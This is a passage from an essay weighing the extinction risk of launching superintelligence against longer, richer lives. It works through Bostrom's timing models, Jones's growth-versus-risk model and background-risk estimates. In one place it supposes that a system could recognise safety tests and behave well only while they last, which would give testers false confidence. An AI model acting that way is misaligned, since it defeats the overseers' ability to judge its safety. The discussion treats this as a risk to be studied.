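| Diminishing returns | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting matters most when safety research makes little or no progress. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking then drops from 97% to 44%. If the risk is above that level and researchers can't reduce it, nobody should ever launch. If life after launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%.

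For people alive today, some of the longer waits would also amount to a permanent halt. With the discount, if the risk is 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, it is best to wait 142 years, and nobody alive today would live to see that launch. Bostrom's models therefore support stopping for good, as far as existing people are concerned, if the danger is large and slow to fall and people care little about living for centuries. Yudkowsky believes the danger is of that kind, but most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey don't.

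In a later version, the speed of safety research varies. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they can study the finished system before release. He assumes that they could then reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, with slower progress after that. If such a system existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be about 16 months. If it were due in five years and people could speed up the work, they should do so and launch 3.7 years early. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the system quickly and then take their time before releasing it.

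The advice depends heavily on that burst of progress, and Bostrom assumes the rates instead of estimating them from evidence. He models imperfect safety tests, in which a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. But a system that recognized the tests and behaved well only while they lasted could pass every time, and testing during the months he most wants to use would then produce false confidence.

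### The full cup

Bostrom discusses a view that would make people much more patient. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that makes a person hardly any better off, just as there is no point in pouring more into a full cup. This is the good-enough argument applied to one life. H.F.'s cup was slightly larger, at about 100 years.

Suppose that only the years before seventy count, and that without superintelligence a thirty-year-old woman can expect to live 36 of her remaining 40, allowing for the chance that she dies young. After a successful launch she could expect about 39.4 of them, so the highest risk of catastrophe she should accept is 1 − 36/39.4, or about 9%. Her eighty-year-old grandmother has already had her seventy years, so she would neither gain from a longer life nor lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that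 on this view the interests of the young should count for more and that superintelligence should arrive significantly later.

Even if the thirty-year-old thinks she will live long enough, that alone doesn't support a halt. If superintelligence also made each year twice as good, her limit would rise from 9% to 54%. It stays low only if she also thinks her years are good enough.

Bostrom replies that people who hold the full cup view confuse age with the problems that usually come with it. People of eighty-five often live with pain, failing abilities and loneliness, so they may understandably not want more years like that. But superintelligence might restore their health, and their friends would still be alive too. He asks why a year should then stop being valuable just because seventy others came before it.

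He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Patients still alive a year later would trade even less time.

This reply works against a strict limit at seventy. Hardly anyone thinks a healthy woman of seventy-five should refuse antibiotics because she has had enough life.

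The hospital study supports Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a healthy year at no more than 12/11 of a sick one, or about 9% more. If even very ill people value better health so little, it is hard to be confident that life after superintelligence would seem twice as good to them. The patients' reluctance to give up time also doesn't show that they would have gambled it for a thousand more years.

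The reply doesn't refute a milder version of the view, in which later years could always be worth something, but less and less. Suppose that every further forty years counts half as much as the forty before. Then even an endless life is worth only twice as much as forty years, and nobody should accept a risk above 50% to get one. Bostrom's allowance for diminishing returns is much weaker. He takes it from research in health economics, and it's doubtful whether we can infer how people would value their ninth century from their answers to questions about ordinary lifespans.

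### What the models leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the position that Bostrom's paper supports abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what existing people care about. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to a thousand, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or 1%. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

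Bostrom might reply that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Haggstrom anticipates this and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar worry on LessWrong, a discussion site where Bostrom also posted the paper. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up AI, despite its disclaimers.

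In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom conceded that this could well happen. He said he wouldn't defend the paper's view as correct all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, like a party in a parliament, and thinks it useful to study the parts one at a time. That is a normal way to do philosophy. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count, so his critics have some reason to complain about the wording.

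Kulveit also pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks that such concern for family roughly cancels out when deciding when to launch AI. A grandfather may prefer a later launch for the sake of his granddaughter, who has decades left, but she may prefer an earlier one for his sake. Bostrom also suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better.

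The wish that the world not end is different, because no opposite wish cancels it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought ignoring this wish was almost sociopathic. He was confident that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people centuries away. Another commenter agreed with Bostrom and cited a survey in which people who were asked a plain question about human extinction did not consider it uniquely bad.

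People may care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to change the result. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people should wait eight months and can expect 1,120 more years of life. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait eleven years and could still expect 1,008. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Even modest altruism would therefore make the launch much safer, which suggests that the short waits come largely from ignoring future people.

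Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. This isn't quite fair if the prize is 1,400 years, since the gamble is then worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 3%. But if the prize is a million years and nobody discounts the future, a chance of one in 25,000 is enough. Bostrom's later models avoid this problem by giving distant years less weight.

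A commenter objected specifically to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that one can treat the risk more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. The commenter pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would then score the same as a 97% chance that everybody dies. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

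Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only that, given the assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy for any risk up to that level. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Both replies are reasonable, but neither refutes the commenter's main point that a higher average isn't enough to justify a policy likely to kill most people.

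The models also assume death is the worst possible outcome, but another commenter feared that a few powerful people could use superintelligence to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the first model's limit would fall from 97% to just under 50%.

### How much of the gain needs superintelligence?

A halt would not cause all of the 170,000 daily deaths. Many of these people would die even if someone launched a safe superintelligence tomorrow, because new treatments take time to test and distribute. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce mortality quickly, since medicines must pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. Yet in his models, mortality drops as soon as superintelligence arrives. If the treatments took fifteen years to reach most people, many of today's ninety-year-olds would die before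 receiving them, with or without a halt.

People could also get some of the benefits without superintelligence. Under a permanent halt, scientists would keep existing AI, along with the methods that raised world life expectancy from just over 30 years in 1900 to about 73 today. But most of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and middle age. Curing every cancer would add only a few years to the average life, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Living for anything like Bostrom's 1,400 years would require stopping ageing, and he describes progress towards that as slow so far.

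A halt is easier to defend if medicine can extend life without more capable AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for a 1,400-year life, depending on how long people would live under a halt. It assumes a choice between developing more capable AI now and never developing it, and that life afterwards would be no better than before.

| Average years left under a halt | Highest acceptable risk, no discount | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount |
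|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 96% | 34% |
| 100 | 93% | 23% |
| 200 | 86% | 12% |

Better medicine greatly changes how much risk people should accept to get superintelligence if they discount the future, but hardly changes it if they value every year equally. If people who discount the future could expect another 200 years without superintelligence, they should accept at most a 12% risk for the further years it could bring. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey puts the risk at 10%.

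Bostrom recognizes that medical breakthroughs would favor longer waits. Suppose we became confident that within five years, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90%. Most people alive today could then expect to live another fifty years, so it might make sense to spend all that time making AI safer. The fifty-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

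In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also models a case where a finished system is ready for release and mortality has already fallen to its lowest level. With a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. The best pause is still temporary because Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence would be both longer and twice as good. Even people who no longer died would eventually want that better life, unless they thought their lives were already good enough.

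But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter found this odd, since the paper models safety research in so much detail and the likelihood of a breakthrough could change the best launch date by decades. Another commenter objected to framing the choice as superintelligence or nothing, arguing that people could build ambitious tools for medicine and other fields without giving any of them general abilities. Bostrom allows that a breakthrough could come from specialized AI.

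A strict halt would also stop such tools from improving. Exempting medical AI would reduce the loss to people alive today, provided regulators could tell a better tool for studying ageing from a step towards superintelligence. That may be hard, because a system good enough to plan experiments and interpret the results would probably be good at research in general, including AI research.

One commenter suggested that cryonics could also help people wait, without depending on AI. It involves preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, a person who dies during a halt may still have a chance at a longer life. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, though very few sign up. He agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would make it reasonable to wait longer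 for superintelligence. If we could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilization, he said, even a view that counts only existing people would favor a much slower and more cautious pace.

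## How much extinction risk could a better life justify?

Bostrom's models are mostly about extra years of life. People might also want superintelligence because it would make them richer or answer questions that have puzzled humans for centuries. The extinction risk worth taking for these benefits depends on how good life already is and how much better it could get.

### Aaronson's 2%

In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on safety, published a blog post called *Should GPT exist?* In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name refers to the German legend in which Faust sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter might be as high as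 2%. The answers he wanted included what came before the Big Bang, why there is anything at all, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

A Faust parameter means little unless we know what someone would gain by taking the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, even though 1% is half of Aaronson's figure. Häggström also writes that Aaronson would accept 2% because AI might save us from other dangers, but the definition of the Faust parameter mentions only the answers.

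In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. This 2% is the risk he expects, whereas his Faust parameter is the risk he would accept, and someone could agree with him about the second but not the first. A commenter on the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30%. Anyone who believed that and shared Aaronson's Faust parameter would want AI stopped.

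### The same risk at every release

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new model from OpenAI's competitors. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

so by then humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. After 100 releases, its chance of having survived would be 13%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

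This treats the risk from each release as independent. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about whether systems of this kind are dangerous at all, surviving the first ten releases is a reason to worry less about the eleventh. But the eleventh system is also more capable than the earlier ones, so their good behavior is limited evidence about its safety.

Risks can also continue forever without adding up to near certainty if they shrink fast enough. If the first release carried a 1% risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. A permanent halt is the extreme case, in which the risk from new models drops to zero.

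Whether it makes sense to accept the same 2% risk again also depends on whether the next model would improve life as much as the last one did. It might improve life less if people are already well off.

### When to switch the AI off

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an advanced AI that people can run for as long as they like before shutting it down for good. While it runs, consumption per person (the value of what someone uses in a year) grows at a yearly rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. If consumption starts at c₀ and the AI runs for T years, then

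consumption afterwards = c₀e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then live at the new level forever.

Deciding whether to run the AI for another year means comparing what people would gain with what they might lose. The gain is g, the percentage by which their consumption rises. The expected loss is δ multiplied by the value of a year of life. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

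Suppose growth is 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and the yearly extinction risk is 1%. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption but brings an expected loss of 6% (1% of six), so people should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop at once. With 10% growth, the gain and the expected loss are equal at a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

If they go on, they get richer, and the calculation changes. An extra dollar means less to a rich person, so a year of life is worth more dollars. Write u(c) for how good a year is at consumption c, and u′(c) for how much an extra dollar adds. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, is then v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), and people should switch the AI off when

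v(c) = g/δ

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, they stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. If today's consumption is 1, log utility gives v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches ten only when people are 55 times as rich as today. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches ten when they are 57% richer.

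| γ | Time to run the AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | At 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% | Stop at once |

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration, so the table is not a forecast. Surprisingly, people in every row eventually stop for good, even if they value growth enough to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for it. As long as the yearly danger stays constant and the only benefit is wealth, the disagreement is about when to halt.

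The simple model also assumes that growth ends when the AI is switched off, which makes stopping look worse than it would be. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes instead that the economy keeps growing at 2% a year without the AI. With close to log utility, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, where the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer, people should no longer switch it on at all.

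### A ceiling just above us

When γ is greater than 1, money can raise well-being only up to a limit. In Jones's calculation, with γ = 2 and death counted as 0, that limit is 7 and the average American today is at 6, so even infinite wealth would add only one unit.

Suppose an AI would either kill everyone or make everyone infinitely rich overnight. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, the gamble is worth taking only if

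(1 − x) × 7 > 6

where x is the chance of extinction. So x has to be below one in seven, or about 14%. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is one in thirteen.

These limits are simple arithmetic from Jones's parameters. The singularity results Jones reports come from a more detailed model and are lower, at 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. In that model people grow 2% richer every year without AI, so they would get part of the way to the ceiling anyway. If existing AI kept the economy growing at 4% a year after a halt, the 7.1% would fall to 4.8% by the same formula. With log utility there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth, which Jones finds unappealing.

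The ceiling expresses the good-enough argument mathematically. In the earlier example, settling was worth 100 and a successful superintelligence 1,000. On Jones's scale with γ = 2, if settling is worth 100, infinite wealth is worth only about 117. Under satisficing, moving the good-enough line from 100 to 101 reversed the verdict. Jones's scale avoids this problem because it has no such line. Every improvement counts for something, but later ones count for very little.

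It doesn't support a halt under all circumstances, though. The AI experts in the study that Digital Watch summarised gave extinction a 3% chance. At that risk, in Jones's richer model, someone with γ = 2 would gamble on infinite wealth and someone with γ = 3 would refuse. Both would refuse at the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey, and both would accept at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A ceiling on well-being also limits how many times people can accept Häggström's 2% risk. Each gamble is worth taking only if well-being afterwards, multiplied by the chance of survival, is at least as high as well-being before. If every gamble in a series passes this test, the chance of surviving the whole series is at least the starting well-being divided by the final well-being. With γ = 2, that ratio is never less than 6/7, so people who start where we are now should take at most seven such gambles.

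Without a ceiling, there is no such limit. Houlden mentions the well-known case of a repeated coin toss in which one side brings extinction and the other slightly more than doubles total welfare. Each toss is worth taking if we go by expected value, but the chance of surviving ten is less than one in a thousand.

The weak point is the height of the ceiling. Houlden reports an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise it. A king who owned all the gold in the world a thousand years ago still couldn't have bought an antibiotic. If superintelligence invents things as far beyond our medicine and entertainment as ours are beyond the king's, we can infer little about the most money could do for our grandchildren from the most it can do for us today. In the one-off gamble, raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 raises the acceptable risk from 14% to 25%, and a ceiling of 12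 raises it to 50%. Defenders of a halt can't measure the new ceiling from how people spend money now, because nobody can buy the products yet.

### Why longer life is different

In these models, extra money quickly loses its value as a person gets richer, but extra years of life don't. Someone who can already buy everything they want still wants to be alive next year. Jones says that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because a person killed by cancer and a person killed by AI both lose their remaining years.

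His richer model compares never using the AI with using it permanently, which carries a one-time risk of extinction on the first day. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI leaves this death rate unchanged and if AI halves it.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
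|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than going from 10% growth to infinite wealth. Most of the effect comes from discounting. People in the model discount the future by 1% a year, and their 1% yearly risk of dying works like a further discount, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes a lifetime worth a third more. An AI that did this without making anyone richer would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

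If AI abolished death from ordinary causes and brought infinite wealth, Jones's formula with γ = 2 would justify a risk of about 54%. Bostrom's simplest model gives a much higher figure, 97%, mainly because it doesn't discount the future.

Someone who defends a halt because life is good enough therefore has to assume two limits, one on how good a year of life can be and another on how many years are worth having. Many people would accept the first, since they doubt that billionaires are much happier than comfortable teachers. The second is Bostrom's "full cup", and far fewer people believe in it while they are healthy.

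They could also argue that medicine will improve without more capable AI. If the AI of 2026 and ordinary research brought half the improvement, cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.75%, the limit for infinite wealth with γ = 2 would fall from 30% to 20%.

### Future people

Jones's model includes later generations, but they hardly affect the result. With the 2% discount, welfare a century from now counts about a seventh as much as the same welfare today, and welfare two centuries from now counts about a fiftieth as much. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and might accept less risk.

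Lowering the discount rate gives later generations more weight. If AI brings only wealth, this pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, even for infinite wealth, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited gain. This result supports a halt more than any other in the paper.

But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount pushes the limit above 90%, even with γ = 3. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster for ever, and most of the benefit comes from additional people. Jones replies with an example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan. Without a discount, a utilitarian would still accept a 50% risk for this.

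The limit therefore depends heavily on how much extra people count. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if twice as many people are twice as good, and 36% if each doubling of the population adds the same amount of value. It falls to 8% if extra people add less and less value and the total approaches a ceiling. The 8% figure assumes a ceiling on the value of a whole world, which is much harder to defend than a ceiling on what money can do for one person. harsimony also warns that a society that applied the rule that twice as many people are twice as good at one turning point after another would be sure to ruin itself.

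### How fast does money lose its value?

With log utility, people in Jones's model accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for 10% growth, but with γ = 3 they refuse a one-in-fifty chance, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on the true value of γ. Economists estimate γ from how people save, work and deal with financial risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude from this research that 0.7 to 2 comfortably covers the reasonable values, and they prefer 1.5. harsimony also puts it at around 1.5.

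Jones didn't report results for γ = 1.5, but his formulas imply that the highest acceptable extinction risk would be about 10% for an AI that brings 10% growth without lengthening lives, and about 17% for one that brings infinite wealth. The 10% limit is almost exactly the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, so a small change in either the risk or γ could turn a case for building AI into a case for stopping.

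Growiec and Prettner get a much lower limit with the same γ. They model a planner who decides on everyone's behalf, comparing growth of 30% a year under AI with 1.75% without it and discounting the future by 3% a year. With log utility, the planner accepts up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5 the limit falls to 0.28%, and with γ = 2 to about one in 87,000.

The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes largely from how they set the point at which life is no better than death. Jones estimates how much better living is than being dead from the value people place on their lives. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life is worth nothing at the subsistence level, below which people die, and improves as consumption rises. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would be right if people could survive on about a dollar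 a year. At that multiple, life today is within half a percent of the best it can get in their model, so there is almost nothing left to gain. If we consumed 100 times the subsistence level instead, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%.

The discount rate leads to another odd result. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over, which would mean 2222 or later if AI took over this year. Few supporters of either a halt or faster progress would accept that.

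Using any of these estimates of γ also raises a deeper problem. A worker who turns down a risky investment is thinking about his own pension, which is very different from deciding how much risk to take with the survival of the species. Growiec and Prettner admit that this is uncharted territory. They note that people may accept more danger to themselves than they would want humanity to accept, since someone who dies can leave children behind but extinction would leave no descendants. If so, the real limits on acceptable risk should be lower than the ones in these models.

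It might be better to ask people directly how much risk they would accept. After Häggström wrote that ordinary people would dismiss even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a far longer life, a commenter answered that they would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. Häggström replied that this clashed with his experience, though he conceded that his evidence was anecdotal. He thought that anyone taking such a risk should at least ask ordinary people for permission.

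### Paying to lower the risk

So far we have treated the risk as fixed, but people could try to reduce it before they decide. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if money loses its value slowly and people either discount the future little or get the larger reduction. Otherwise, the loss from delay outweighs the gain in safety. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.3% more valuable. Houlden then let people choose how long to pause, and at first found that pausing was seldom worthwhile. A correction Houlden added in August 2025 says that a coding error had kept the program from finding the best answer and that, with the new code, a pause is worthwhile in two of the cases, so the original table is a poor argument against pausing.

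Spending money might also reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much safety is worth to people alive today. He compares the danger to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

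How much to spend on safety also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, the risk over the next decade is 1%. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. People should then spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for ten years, even if they care nothing for future generations. Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With modest concern for future generations, the average rose to 18.4%.

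Growiec and Prettner find that even with log utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure applies to people whose consumption is growing by 30% a year, so the loss is less severe than it sounds. Cutting their consumption to an eighth would set them back about seven years.

Spending on safety research can make a halt unnecessary only if it removes enough of the danger. Suppose the risk is 10% and, as in Jones's main case, spending cannot remove half of it. The remaining 5% is just above the 4.9% risk that someone with γ = 2 would accept for 10% growth, so that person should refuse to build the AI. But if the AI would also halve the death rate, their limit rises to 29%, and they should build it even if safety research removes none of the risk.

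## Would a halted civilization stay safe, stable and free?

A permanent halt would remove the danger from new AI but leave background risk, the continuing chance of catastrophe from other causes, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Premise 4 of the good-enough argument is that a civilization that halted AI would keep what it has. With a 10% risk of extinction from superintelligence, as in the earlier example, a halt is the safer way to keep a good-enough world only if the halted world has more than a 90% chance of lasting. That chance depends on how long it has to last, falling from almost 100% over the next year to almost zero over the next billion years.

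### Risks that grow with time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation and adds up as long as the situation lasts, so an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth within twenty years than within ten. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes (*State vs. step risk*). A family living under a crumbling cliff faces a state risk every night they stay, and a step risk if they drive away over an icy pass. Background risk is a state risk, while launching a superintelligence is mostly a step risk.

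Suppose a halted world has a constant chance r of extinction per century. It then lasts 1/r centuries on average, so a risk of 10% gives it about a thousand years. Launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability p, and otherwise changes the risk per century to r′. The average number of centuries humanity has left is

halt: 1/r

launch: (1 − p)/r′

Launching therefore lengthens humanity's expected survival only if

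p < 1 − r′/r

If superintelligence would halve the background risk, launching it is worth it at any p below 50%. If it would remove nine tenths of that risk, the limit is 90%. If it would leave the risk unchanged, no gamble is worth taking.

This rule depends only on the ratio of the two risks. If the background risk were 0.001% per century, a halted world could expect to last ten million years. Under the rule, its inhabitants should accept almost a 50% chance of dying this year to double that to twenty million if they survive. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble, and someone who thinks ten million years is enough has no reason to.

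Someone who wants to keep a good-enough world would do better to compare the chances of surviving a chosen period. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ with a halt and (1 − p)(1 − r′)ⁿ with a launch. In this comparison, the size of the background risk matters a great deal.

### How large is the background risk?

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses many of his other estimates. Ord gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers a 1 in 30 chance each. Nanotechnology, dystopian regimes and a few other dangers together get 1 in 50, while nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 1 in 1,000 each. Without AI, his figures add up to about 9%, or 1 in 11.

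The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced much lower figures. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, as Hadshar reports. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves roughly 1 in 125 per century. But their forecasts for nuclear war, biological threats and natural disasters add up to only 0.09% by 2100, or about 1 in 860 per century. The two results differ because the forecasters estimated the total separately and medians don't have to add up.

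The table shows how long a halted world would last on each estimate. The last column shows when the accumulated background risk reaches 10%, the same as the one-time risk in the example.

| Estimate | Background risk per century | Average life of a halted world | Time until the risk reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, everything except AI | 1 in 11 | 1,100 years | 110 years |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 1 in 125 | 12,500 years | 1,300 years |
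| Superforecasters, named causes only | 1 in 860 | 86,000 years | 9,000 years |
| Ord, natural disasters only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 105,000 years |

In every row, a halt is safer for people alive today and their children. But H.F. imagined a world that would last for more than 10,000 years. If a successful superintelligence would end all danger, the halt is safer over that period only in the last row. If it would only halve the background risk, the times in the last column roughly double, and the halt is safer in the third row too.

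These numbers deserve little trust. Ord says that his could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly precise. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that he overestimates the danger from both AI and engineered pandemics. If so, both launching and halting would be safer than he estimates. The answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks*, a commenter pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

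Uncertainty about the background risk also makes a halted world's expected lifespan longer than the average risk would suggest. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 11 or 1 in 10,000 per century. A world with the average of those two risks would last about 2,200 years. But there is a 50% chance that the risk is the lower one, in which case the world would last a million years on average, so the expected lifespan is about 500,000 years. The same effect can favor launching superintelligence, because even a small chance that it would make humanity almost perfectly safe greatly increases our expected lifespan.

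Bostrom judged the dangers of staying at the pre-AI level to be low compared with those of moving to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on his book, includes an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of another civilization, so perhaps something usually destroys civilizations before they spread. Amodei argues that it probably isn't a rogue superintelligence, since that would spread through space itself and we might see it. If so, that is a reason to worry more about other dangers. The evidence is weak, because we might also see no other civilizations if life rarely begins, and we are already past that step. A commenter also noted that an AI could kill its makers and then not spread through space.

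### Would superintelligence make the world safer?

The case against a halt requires both that the world is dangerous and that superintelligence would make it safer and keep it safer. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 9% risk every century, saving it from one disaster gains only about eleven more centuries on average. The gain is huge only if we are living through a "time of perils" that will end. Anyone who opposes a halt because nuclear war or a pandemic would eventually destroy a halted civilization therefore has to explain why the same disasters wouldn't also destroy one with superintelligence.

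One answer is that superintelligence could find vaccines in days, detect secret weapons programs and help governments keep the peace, but the same abilities would help attackers. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks science will probably discover some eventually without superintelligence, and much sooner with it. An AI that did exactly what its user asked would offer no protection if the user belonged to a doomsday cult. So r′ could be higher than r, in which case launching would shorten humanity's expected survival even if the launch itself were perfectly safe.

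Nielsen's argument gives only limited support for a halt, because it implies that a halted world with active laboratories would still discover these recipes, but later. A supporter of a halt could reply that the delay would give people time to prepare defenses. Nielsen says he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

### Is standing still dangerous?

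In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity could stagnate at an unsustainable level of technology. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff, who can't stay safe by clinging to the same spot. A world that had stopped at 1920s technology would have kept burning coal and never developed cheap solar power. If progress stopped in 2026, people might be able to engineer a plague but have no good way to contain it.

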